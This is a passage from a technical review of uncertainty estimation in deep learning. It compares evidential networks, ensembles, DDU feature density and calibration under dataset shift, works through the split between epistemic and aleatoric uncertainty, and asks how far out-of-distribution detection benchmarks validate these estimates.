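Adding an explicit "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

### Evidential networks

Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a distribution over class probabilities and uses the spread of this distribution as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that such networks are better understood as out-of-distribution detectors. The spread doesn't vanish even with unlimited training data, and they conclude that when these methods work on practical tasks,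 it is despite poor uncertainty estimates.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compares the spread that evidential networks learn with a reference distribution and finds that the two generally don't match. The training objective includes a penalty that limits how much uncertainty the network can express, so the estimates have no quantitative meaning. Out-of-distribution detection depends only on their order, though, which probably explains the good benchmark results.

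These results are not universal, since evidential networks did poorly in the ImageNet benchmark of Hofman and colleagues. The criticism of the networks' uncertainty estimates doesn't depend on which benchmark result is typical, because it compares them with a reference distribution and uses no out-of-distribution dataset.

### Confidence on foreign inputs

Detectors often miss foreign images because the network gives them high confidence. Li and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images and measured the share of foreign images it also accepted. MSP accepted an average of 66.5% across 14 networks and three foreign sets. Three other scores based on the network's outputs also accepted more than 60% on average. Even the largest DINOv2 network accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images with MSP.

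Some of this confidence is unfounded. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. An ensemble would help here only if its members disagreed about dogs.

In other cases the confidence may be justified. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The threshold accepted 95.6% of the examples in SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and Li and colleagues count this as a failure of detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. If BART judges captions as accurately as other text, its epistemic uncertainty on them should be low, and a good estimate of it would fail the test in the same way.

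### Ensembles that stop disagreeing

Ensembles can fail the test because their members agree too much. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks, and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, while varying network size and training set size. They expected disagreement, measured by mutual information, to be highest for large networks trained on few images, since such networks can fit the data in many ways. On CIFAR-10, they instead found a region of low mutual information there, the "hole" of the title. The problem did not show up in accuracy, because the larger networks were more accurate.

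The hole affected detection. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on few images, so SVHN's house numbers tended to have lower mutual information than the in-distribution photographs. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on many images, which the researchers could not explain. Detection worked well for large networks trained on many images.

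Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation. Suppose two committees each contain one model that is certain of class A and one that is certain of class B. Each committee averages to 50/50, so the mutual information is zero between the committees but 0.693 nats within each. In general, the disagreement among all the models is the disagreement between committees plus the average disagreement within them. As committees grow, their averages converge and only the disagreement within them remains. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may itself act as a committee, with many internal units whose differences average out before the output.

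To test the explicit version, Kirsch grouped 24 CIFAR-10 networks into ever larger committees. As the committees grew, the mutual information between them shrank and the AUROC on SVHN slowly declined. The decline was modest, but Kirsch notes it was as large as the gap between leading methods and simple baselines.

In Kirsch's experiment on handwritten digits, widening the networks in a ten-member ensemble left accuracy about the same but lowered mutual information, which measures disagreement among the members, even on clothing images. The AUROC for separating digits from clothing still rose slightly. When two ensembles are equally accurate but give very different estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the estimates can hardly both be right, yet the ensemble with less disagreement gets a slightly higher benchmark score.

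Kirsch also recovered much of the lost disagreement from a single wide network by searching within it for ten sub-networks that each still fitted the training data. Their mutual information was close to that of an ensemble of wide networks. This fits the committee explanation but doesn't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. The recovered ensemble was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's entropy.

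These experiments don't show how much disagreement would have been correct. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem where the answer is known. A hidden coin flip decides whether the label at a certain input is 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the training data carry no information about the coin. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. The mutual information of an ensemble of eight small networks, which measures their disagreement, fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end because all the networks had learned the best available prediction, 50/50.

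Young's proof covers networks that learn across many possible versions of a problem and converge to the same best prediction. It doesn't cover ensembles trained once on a single dataset, but these can also agree where their predictions should be uncertain. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles of graph neural networks agreed even when covariate shift increased their errors. Averaging their predictions improved the likelihood by less than 3%.

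The evidence from language models is less discouraging. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits a model's avoidable loss into a part that averaging an ensemble removes, which reflects disagreement among its members, and a part that remains because the members share the same errors. Both shrink as models grow, but the shared part shrinks faster. In one model family, ten times as many parameters would cut the disagreement by about 31% and the shared error by about 42%.

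Disagreement can therefore fall without a loss of information, since a larger model may have less left to learn. In these models, disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable loss, though the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how much loss no model could avoid. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found more disagreement on specialised text, such as chess games and chemical formulas.

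### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues defend feature distances more carefully. They define epistemic uncertainty as a quantity that is high for an input the model has not seen and falls when that input is added to the training set. Feature density fits this definition because training on an input raises the density around it.

Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), uses one network and works in three steps.

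1. Train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, the limit on stretching distances that SNGP also uses.
2. Fit one Gaussian per class to the training features. An input's density under the weighted sum of these Gaussians is the epistemic score, with low density meaning high uncertainty.
3. Where the density is high, read the entropy of the class probabilities as aleatoric uncertainty. Where it is low, don't trust the entropy.

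The table gives AUROCs on three pairs of datasets. ImageNet-O contains photographs of other classes, chosen because an ImageNet classifier confidently misclassified them. The ensembles had five networks for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet vs ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.507 |
| DDU feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.594 |
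| Mutual information of an ensemble | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.555 |

DDU matches the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a single network, and it leads on ImageNet-O, though no method does well there. AUROC alone would give no more reason to think DDU estimates epistemic uncertainty than to think the same of the Mahalanobis score, which DDU closely resembles.

Mukhoti and colleagues have better evidence from Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many ambiguous ones added. As they trained on larger shares of it, feature density rose, indicating lower epistemic uncertainty, and entropy stayed roughly the same. This is the expected pattern, since more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. They also used each score to choose which images to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. The network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels with DDU, but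 never got beyond about 50% with entropy. The ensemble's mutual information also did well. Feature density did much worse when the network didn't have the special training, so that training matters.

This is good evidence that DDU can distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. It is weaker evidence that density measures uncertainty about a prediction, because an input with unusual features can still have an obvious label. For example, an image of a rare dog breed may be easy to classify as a dog rather than a cat. DDU would assign such an image high epistemic uncertainty, while mutual information would be close to zero.

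The density also doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. Gaussians fitted to 50 and to 5,000 examples give the same density everywhere if their means and covariances match, though the classifier's epistemic uncertainty is usually much lower with 5,000. DDU's score rose with more data on Dirty-MNIST because the features and the fit changed, which isn't guaranteed to happen every time.

### Far datasets as a minimum check

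A more modest defence of the benchmark is that it screens out bad methods. Fellaji and Pennerath list higher average uncertainty on plainly different data as one of three properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. On this view, a CIFAR-10 model that is at least as certain about house numbers as about held-out photographs has a faulty estimate, but passing the check doesn't show that an estimate is good. Far datasets suit this purpose better than near ones because the model is more clearly ignorant about them.

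The check has caught real faults, including the uncertainty hole, where the AUROC was below chance. It works when there is an independent reason to expect high epistemic uncertainty on the foreign inputs. That reason is strong for a network trained only on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, weak for a network pretrained on a huge collection that may include the foreign images, and absent for the periodic model.

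Passing, however, is compatible with estimates that are wrong by any factor. Young proves this for linear models that have more weights than training examples and fit those examples exactly. Gradient descent never changes the weights in directions that the training inputs don't cover, so the members of an ensemble keep their random starting values there. If α is the standard deviation of those starting values, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input x is

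α² × (length of the part of x that the training inputs don't cover)²

The exact Bayesian answer has the same form, with the standard deviation τ of the prior in place of α. If α is a tenth of τ, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of the correct value, and if α is ten times τ, it is a hundred times the correct value. Both ensembles rank all inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC on every out-of-distribution dataset.

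The minimum check therefore shows only whether a method passes or fails, and gives no reason to prefer a method with an AUROC of 0.98 to one with 0.97. Another property on Fellaji and Pennerath's list, that average uncertainty on held-out data should fall as the training set grows, is just as easy to test. On CIFAR-10, the mutual information of their ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks instead rose as they added images, until the training set had about a thousand.

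## Does calibration under shift agree with OOD detection?

Researchers can test calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, by corrupting ordinary test images. This works because a blurred CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat still has a correct label, whereas a house number fits none of the ten classes. The detectors with the highest AUROC on foreign datasets often become poorly calibrated as the images get worse, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a model's uncertainty estimates are good in general.

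### Three ways to score a probability

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups predictions by confidence, meaning the highest class probability, and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The result depends somewhat on how one draws the groups. The *Brier score* does not use groups. It is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, summed over the classes. The *negative log-likelihood* is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Both are averages over the test images, and lower is better.

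Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.9 on every clean image and gets 90% of them right. On corrupted images its confidence drops to 0.8, but its accuracy drops to 60%.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.325 |
| Corrupted images | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.778 |
| Corrupted images, confidence corrected | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.673 |

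The last row shows what the model would have scored with a confidence of 0.6. The Brier score and the log-likelihood are still worse than on clean images because the model makes more mistakes.

In this example, every corrupted image has lower confidence than every clean one, so confidence detects corruption with an AUROC of 1, even though the model is badly overconfident on the corrupted images. AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence, so it doesn't measure whether confidence fell by the right amount for the model to be calibrated.

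A model can also stay calibrated under shift and fail at OOD detection. If a model gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10% for every image, it is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Corruption doesn't change how common each class is, so the model stays perfectly calibrated at any severity. But it gives every image the same score, so its AUROC against any OOD dataset is 0.5.

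Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, use an uninformative model to show the weakness of ECE. The Brier score and the log-likelihood are *proper scoring rules*, so a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. They penalise the uninformative model, which has a Brier score of 0.90.

### The first large test under graded shift

Ovadia and colleagues argued that tests of uncertainty are most meaningful under shift, and ran the first large comparison of this kind. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits, tested a newsgroup classifier on text from newsgroups it wasn't trained on, and randomly replaced categories in a dataset of 37 million advertisements.

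The methods included a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's class scores by one number, T, chosen to maximize the likelihood of held-out data from the training distribution. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident.

The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over all corrupted versions of each dataset.

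| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration worsened with increasing shift for every method. Good calibration on ordinary test images did not usually carry over to shifted ones. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images and mild corruptions, but its error grew quickly as the corruptions became stronger. On the advertisements, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

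Ensembles did best overall, mainly because they held up under severe corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Plain networks with twice as many filters showed no such gain, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage. But variational inference, which fits a simple distribution over the weights, did best on the digits, and dropout had a lower ECE than ensembles on the advertisements.

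The study also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN images. The temperature-scaled network had the highest entropy of all the methods on these images, yet it was much worse calibrated than the ensemble under strong corruption. A temperature T above 1 also raises the entropy of familiar images, so high entropy on foreign images doesn't guarantee good separation. With only two classes, T doesn't affect the AUROC of the confidence score, because dividing the logits by T never changes which of two images has the higher confidence. In that case, temperature scaling can improve or worsen a model's calibration without changing its result on the detection benchmark.

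### Detecting foreign images without ranking errors

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested methods that need only one network and one forward pass, including SNGP and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU). Most of these methods output a distance or density, not a probability, so ECE doesn't apply to them. Postels and colleagues instead measured how well each score ranks wrong predictions above correct ones, again as an AUROC. They call this calibration, but "error ranking" is a better name, since multiplying a score by ten would not change the result.

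The table compares error ranking on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with detection of images from two other datasets. DCU and MIR, like DDU, fit Gaussians to a network's internal features. DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart, and MIR trains it to keep enough information to reconstruct the input.

| Method | Ranking errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 |
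|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.638 |

DCU was the best OOD detector by a wide margin, but it ranked errors only slightly better than the entropy of a plain network, which scored 0.782. Dropout ranked errors best but was mediocre at detecting SVHN. SNGP did well on both tasks. It was the only single-pass method that beat plain entropy at ranking errors on both corrupted CIFAR-10 and corrupted CIFAR-100, and it is also the only one that derives its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities.

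DDU did badly on both tests, although Mukhoti and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.979 for it on SVHN. The size of the gap suggests that DDU depends heavily on the network and its training, so the 0.673 may partly reflect a poor version of the method.

Postels and colleagues attribute the weakness of feature density to features containing a lot of information that is irrelevant to whether the prediction is right. They also argue that, unlike OOD detection, error ranking is impossible without taking the classifier into account. That is too strong, because they pooled clean and corrupted images, and errors are more common among the corrupted ones. Suppose half the images are clean, with 90% accuracy, and half are corrupted, with 50% accuracy. A program that detects corruption perfectly but uses no information about the classifier would get an AUROC of 0.74 for ranking errors. Methods that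 detect unusual images well therefore had an advantage in this test, which makes their weak results stronger evidence that they rank errors poorly.

A fairer objection is that error ranking tests total uncertainty, so ambiguous images can count against a good epistemic score, but ambiguity can't explain the worst result. In simulated driving scenes with changing daylight and rain, DDU scored 0.467 at ranking wrongly classified pixels, slightly worse than chance, while plain entropy scored 0.854.

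### When accurate Bayesian averaging does worse

The near-exact posterior samples of Izmailov and colleagues were slightly better than a deep ensemble at detecting CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But on CIFAR-10 images with the same 16 types of corruption, the samples had the worst accuracy and likelihood of the five methods compared, and a single ordinary network did better at high intensities. With the strongest pixelation, averaging predictions over the samples classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for the single network, although the average had been over five points more accurate on clean images.

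Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explained this in a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, with value zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero in training, so it doesn't affect how well the network fits the data, and its posterior is the same as its prior.

This is harmless as long as the corners stay black. But suppose noise raises 100 corner pixels to 0.5, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1. The noise then adds a random amount with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5²) = 5 to the input of every hidden unit, and each sampled network passes a different distortion to its next layer. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes the weights on these pixels towards zero, so the trained network ignores the corners. An ensemble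 averages such networks, so it is protected in the same way.

Black corners are the simplest case of a general problem. Whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant across the training images, the posterior equals the prior in that direction. The same happens in convolutional layers with small image patches. Noise tends to break these regularities, whereas shifting or rotating the image tends to preserve them. This matches where the Bayesian networks did badly. A prior that allows little variation in the directions where the training images hardly vary made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles. They still lost to a single network on some corruptions, such as changed contrast.

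This mechanism affects the two tests in opposite ways. Random weights in unused directions make the sampled networks disagree when an input is unusual in those directions, which should help detection. Setting the weights to zero protects accuracy but removes the disagreement. De Mathelin and colleagues attributed ensembles' confident agreement in regions without data to the same penalty on large weights.

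The disagreement is the fault of the prior, not the inference. The prior gives real weight to the possibility that the corner pixels matter, which a person would not, and the training images can't settle whether they do.

### Large datasets and pretrained models

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is mainly about separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but it also tests how uncertainty estimates hold up as images get worse. It measures how well the estimates rank wrong predictions above correct ones at each severity separately, so a method can't score better just by detecting the corruption. On ImageNet, this error ranking stayed almost constant while accuracy fell below 25% for every method except the Mahalanobis distance, which was the best at detecting corrupted images but could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10,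 error ranking got worse as accuracy fell.

At the mildest severity, the ECE of most methods was also much more robust on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and two methods even became better calibrated. This doesn't contradict Ovadia and colleagues, whose ImageNet results cover all five severities. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet covers so many kinds of natural image that corruption does less harm to the estimates.

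Pretraining on more data can also reverse the usual pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) studied ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three image classifiers with extensive pretraining. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, these models are underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate but had an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for an older vision transformer that was 81.8% accurate. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer models and rose for the older ones.

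The improvement doesn't show that the newer models recognise unfamiliar images. If a model has a confidence of 0.77 on every image, and is 86% accurate on clean images and 77% accurate on shifted ones, its ECE falls from 0.09 to zero under shift, although its uncertainty hasn't changed and its AUROC is 0.5. Hekler and colleagues give a similar explanation for their result, that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy and so cancelled part of the initial underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence on clean data could therefore worsen calibration under shift. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 at the highest severity. On skin images, after further training, the newer models again became worse calibrated as their accuracy fell.

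In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of these pretrained models were best. For single models, the most effective correction was to add a few photographs of textures to the data used for temperature scaling. This helped even on mammograms, which look nothing like textures, but it often worsened calibration on unshifted data.

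Two of the eight tasks, on tissue slides and chest X-rays, have only two classes. On these tasks, calibrating on the outlier textures can improve calibration under shift without changing how the images rank by confidence, and therefore without improving detection.

Results on satellite images are less hopeful. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put simple classifiers on top of 16 image encoders and simulated disturbances such as cloud. At the third severity level, the encoders' ranking on clean data did little to predict their ranking on disturbed data. On two colour-image datasets, encoders pretrained on satellite images and encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs had almost the same ECE on clean images, 0.023 and 0.024. Under cloud at the third severity level, ECE was 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others.

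Accuracy averaged 0.15 under the heaviest cloud, but the models were still so confident that a rule for abstaining on uncertain images hardly ever applied. Temperature scaling and ensembles didn't fix this. A Gaussian process on top of the encoder roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Lehmann and colleagues also found that cloud and other disturbances moved the satellite encoders' features less than the other encoders' features, although the satellite features lost just as much information about the label. A detector that measures distance in those features would therefore have a weaker signal where the models were most overconfident.

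*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, using networks trained in many different ways. It finds a rank correlation of only −0.17 between ECE on ordinary test images and the performance of 21 detection methods. As expected, networks with lower ECE detect OOD data slightly better, but the correlation is too weak to predict one from the other. It almost disappears for networks trained with heavy data augmentation or improved recipes. In *VOLTA* (2026), two density-based methods, Posterior Networks and the Mahalanobis distance, were the strongest competitors at detecting random noise but were very poorly calibrated on familiar images.

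### Why calibration can't settle the question either

Calibration, unlike detection, has a right answer, but the calibration test cannot replace the detection test. ECE, the Brier score and the log-likelihood depend only on the final prediction, so two ensembles with the same average predictions have the same calibration on any dataset, even if the members of one disagree and those of the other agree. Calibration results therefore cannot show which ensemble's estimates of epistemic uncertainty are right.

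A CIFAR-10 model also can't be calibrated on the inputs that the detection benchmark relies on. It is wrong about every SVHN image, so perfect calibration would require a confidence of zero. With ten classes, the highest probability can't be lower than 0.1, so even the least confident model would have an ECE of 0.1. Ovadia and colleagues reported only confidence and entropy for such data because it has no correct labels.

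A calibration result can still rule out an epistemic estimate when combined with other knowledge. The earlier model had a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 60% on corrupted images. If people can still recognise every image, the best possible predictor would have no loss, so the model's whole loss of 0.778 nats is regret. Its total entropy is only 0.500 nats, and mutual information can't exceed total entropy, so any mutual information estimate from this model must be too low on average.

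If instead the corruption has destroyed so much detail that nobody could do better than 60/40 on any image, the best predictor has a loss of 0.673 nats, and the model's regret is only 0.105 nats. A mutual information of 0.1 would then be about right. The ECE is 0.2 in both cases.

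## Can epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty be separated, and can the separation be benchmarked?

A model can make the same predictions on corrupted images whether its loss on them is nearly all regret or mostly unavoidable. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a definition of each kind of uncertainty and something to check the estimates against. They disagree about the definitions, and many tests of the separation check the epistemic estimates with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, even though the validity of that check is in question.

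### Several quantities under two names

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, and it is usually measured with mutual information. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that these are different quantities. The first is the difference between the entropy of a model's prediction now and its entropy after infinite data. Mutual information depends only on the current model, so it is at best an estimate of that difference.

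Suppose a model predicts the next toss of a coin. It has seen no tosses, so it starts with a uniform distribution over the chance of heads, from 0 to 1. It predicts 50/50, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The average entropy over all the possible chances is 0.5 nats, so the mutual information between the toss and the chance of heads is 0.193 nats. The amount of entropy that endless tosses would remove depends on the coin's actual chance of heads.

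| True chance of heads | Entropy after endless tosses | Entropy removed | Mutual information at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |

The figure of 0.193 is the average amount removed over all the coins that are plausible under the model. It is a reasonable guess before the first toss, but wrong for each of the three coins.

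Researchers also use "epistemic" for feature density and for the entropy of the model's weights, which can be large even when every plausible setting of the weights gives the same prediction. "Aleatoric" may refer to the randomness of the training labels, the randomness of the test labels or the average entropy of the plausible models' predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues also object to Kendall and Gal's claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. The OOD benchmark relies on the assumption that epistemic uncertainty rises in this way.

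They tested mutual information on problems simple enough for exact inference. With few observations, it was often far from the reduction in entropy that infinite data would bring, and closer to the information the next observation would give about the model's parameters. This may explain why mutual information works well for active learning, which is about the next few labels. In their active learning experiments, selecting images to label by mutual information worked better than selecting them by entropy, although entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run reduction.

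### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision instead. Someone has to choose an action a, a loss ℓ(a, z) measures how bad that action is if the outcome is z, and the model supplies beliefs p about z. The uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action:

h(p) = minimum over a of E_p[ℓ(a, z)]

Suppose the model assigns rain a probability of 0.9. If the action is to name a number and the loss is its squared distance from the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), the best number is 0.9. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which is the variance. If the action is to state a probability and the loss is logarithmic, the best choice is again 0.9, and the expected loss is the entropy, 0.325 nats. Variance and entropy are therefore the lowest expected losses in two different decision problems.

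Other decisions give less familiar measures. Suppose treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1 and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 20. If the probability of illness is 10%, treating has an expected loss of 0.9 and waiting has an expected loss of 2, so the uncertainty is the smaller value, 0.9. At 50% the uncertainty falls to 0.5, because treating is then more likely to be right, whereas entropy is higher at 50% than at 10%.

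The reducible part of the uncertainty is the expected loss now minus the average expected loss after infinite new data. It depends on the loss, on how the model learns and on where the new data come from. The source of the new data stops mattering only in special cases, such as exact Bayesian inference with a correct model and data that cover all inputs. Because nobody has infinite data, Bickford Smith and colleagues advise against relying on the split in practice. They recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would help, and judging uncertainty methods by how useful they are for concrete decisions.

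This view also helps with a criticism of mutual information by Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They argue that an epistemic measure should be highest when the model knows nothing, which they represent by treating every probability as equally plausible. For the coin, that gives a mutual information of 0.193 nats. A model that knows the coin has either two heads or two tails knows much more, but its mutual information is higher, at 0.693 nats.

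The objection is correct if epistemic uncertainty means ignorance of the coin's bias. But if it means how much learning the bias would improve the prediction, the second model should have the higher value. Learning which trick coin it has would let the second model predict every toss, while the first model, even after learning the bias, would on average still be predicting a fairly random coin. Mutual information ranks the two models correctly in terms of regret under logarithmic loss.

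Wimmer and colleagues' criticism of the aleatoric estimate is harder to answer. The first model's estimate is 0.5 nats, but the true value could be anywhere between 0 and 0.693. The estimate is an average over the model's beliefs, so errors in those beliefs affect it, and it can change as the model gets more data even if the randomness itself stays the same.

### Uncertainty that more training data cannot remove

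Young proves that the usual definition and the usual measure can contradict each other. In Young's example, the input x is either 0 or 1. All training data lie at x = 0, where each label is the result of a fair coin toss. The label at x = 1 is a hidden bit J, set in advance by a single fair toss.

1. The labels at x = 0 are random whatever J is, so no number of them provides any information about J.
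2. A model that has learned everything it can from the data predicts 50/50 at x = 1. Its total entropy there is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.
3. Anyone who knew J would know the label, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is ln 2.
4. The mutual information is still ln 2 after a million more examples at x = 0, but a single label at x = 1 reduces it to zero.

All of this uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure, and the aleatoric part is zero. But more training data would not remove the uncertainty, so by the usual definition it would have to be aleatoric.

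Young resolves the contradiction by dividing uncertainty according to which data would remove it. A medical example shows the three parts.

| Part | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | No data | The disease progresses at random |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The training data include few patients with a rare condition |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The training data include no children, and the patient is a child |

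The problem also arises when data at x = 1 are rare rather than absent. If each of 50,000 training examples has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being there, the probability that none is there is about 61%, so most of the uncertainty remains on average. Young also considers a noisy version in which the label at x = 1 matches J only 90% of the time. Ten labels from x = 1 reduce the average mutual information from 0.368 to at most 0.006 nats, while any number of labels from x = 0 leaves it unchanged.

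One objection is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same kind. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but notes that reducibility then depends on which data one could collect, as it does for Bickford Smith and colleagues. Young also replies that researchers use the narrower meaning in practice, for example when they validate an estimate by showing that it falls as the training set grows.

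This matters for the OOD benchmark because the common checks test different parts of the uncertainty. Training on more of the same data, as Mukhoti and colleagues did with Dirty-MNIST, tests the sample-reducible part. Testing on foreign datasets mostly concerns the mechanism-reducible part, to the extent that their images have right answers. An estimate could therefore do well on one check and badly on the other without inconsistency.

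Even the rule that epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data has exceptions. Suppose a label Y and a hidden bit J come from two independent fair coin tosses. Knowing J would not help predict Y, so the mutual information between them is zero. If a sensor then reports whether Y and J are equal, knowing J would reveal Y, and the mutual information rises to 0.693 nats. The total uncertainty about Y stays the same, but all of it has changed from aleatoric to epistemic.

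Young found a milder version in a Gaussian process problem, in which the candidate functions behaved the same within the training range but differed beyond it. Average mutual information at a point outside the range rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training examples to 0.0145 with 32.

### What an ensemble would have to do

In the noisy version of the two-input problem, the disagreement of Young's trained ensemble fell almost to zero because every member converged on a probability of 0.5 at x = 1. In an ensemble with the right disagreement, half the members would predict 0.9 there and the other half 0.1.

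At the other extreme, where many models fit the training data exactly, Young used ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and trained on 20 examples, to test the formula that links an ensemble's disagreement to its random starting weights. The measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. It equalled the correct Bayesian variance only where the starting weights had the same spread as the prior.

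The theorems show that neither of these extremes gives the right answer except by coincidence. Practical ensembles lie somewhere between the two, so the theorems do not show how wrong a typical one is. Earlier work by Osband and colleagues suggests a partial remedy, which is to draw each member's starting weights from the prior and keep the member tied to them during training. The ensemble can then behave like samples from the posterior.

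### Learning the spread from single labels

Evidential networks learn a distribution over class probabilities but are trained only on class labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved in 2022 that minimising a loss on these labels does not lead a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

A two-class input with equally many labels of each class shows why. Suppose a network can output either a uniform distribution over the probability of class A, meaning complete ignorance, or a distribution concentrated entirely on 0.5, meaning certainty that the label is a fair coin toss. There are two natural ways to compute the logarithmic loss:

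| Loss | Uniform distribution | Certain that it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then take the logarithm | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Take the logarithm, then average | 1.000 | 0.693 |

Under the first loss, the two outputs score equally well, so the labels cannot determine how much ignorance the network should express. Under the second, the output that expresses certainty has the lower loss, even after a single pair of labels. Designers therefore add a penalty on overconfident outputs, and the strength of that penalty largely determines the spread.

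*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* tested both losses in simulations and found that the learned spread was generally wrong.

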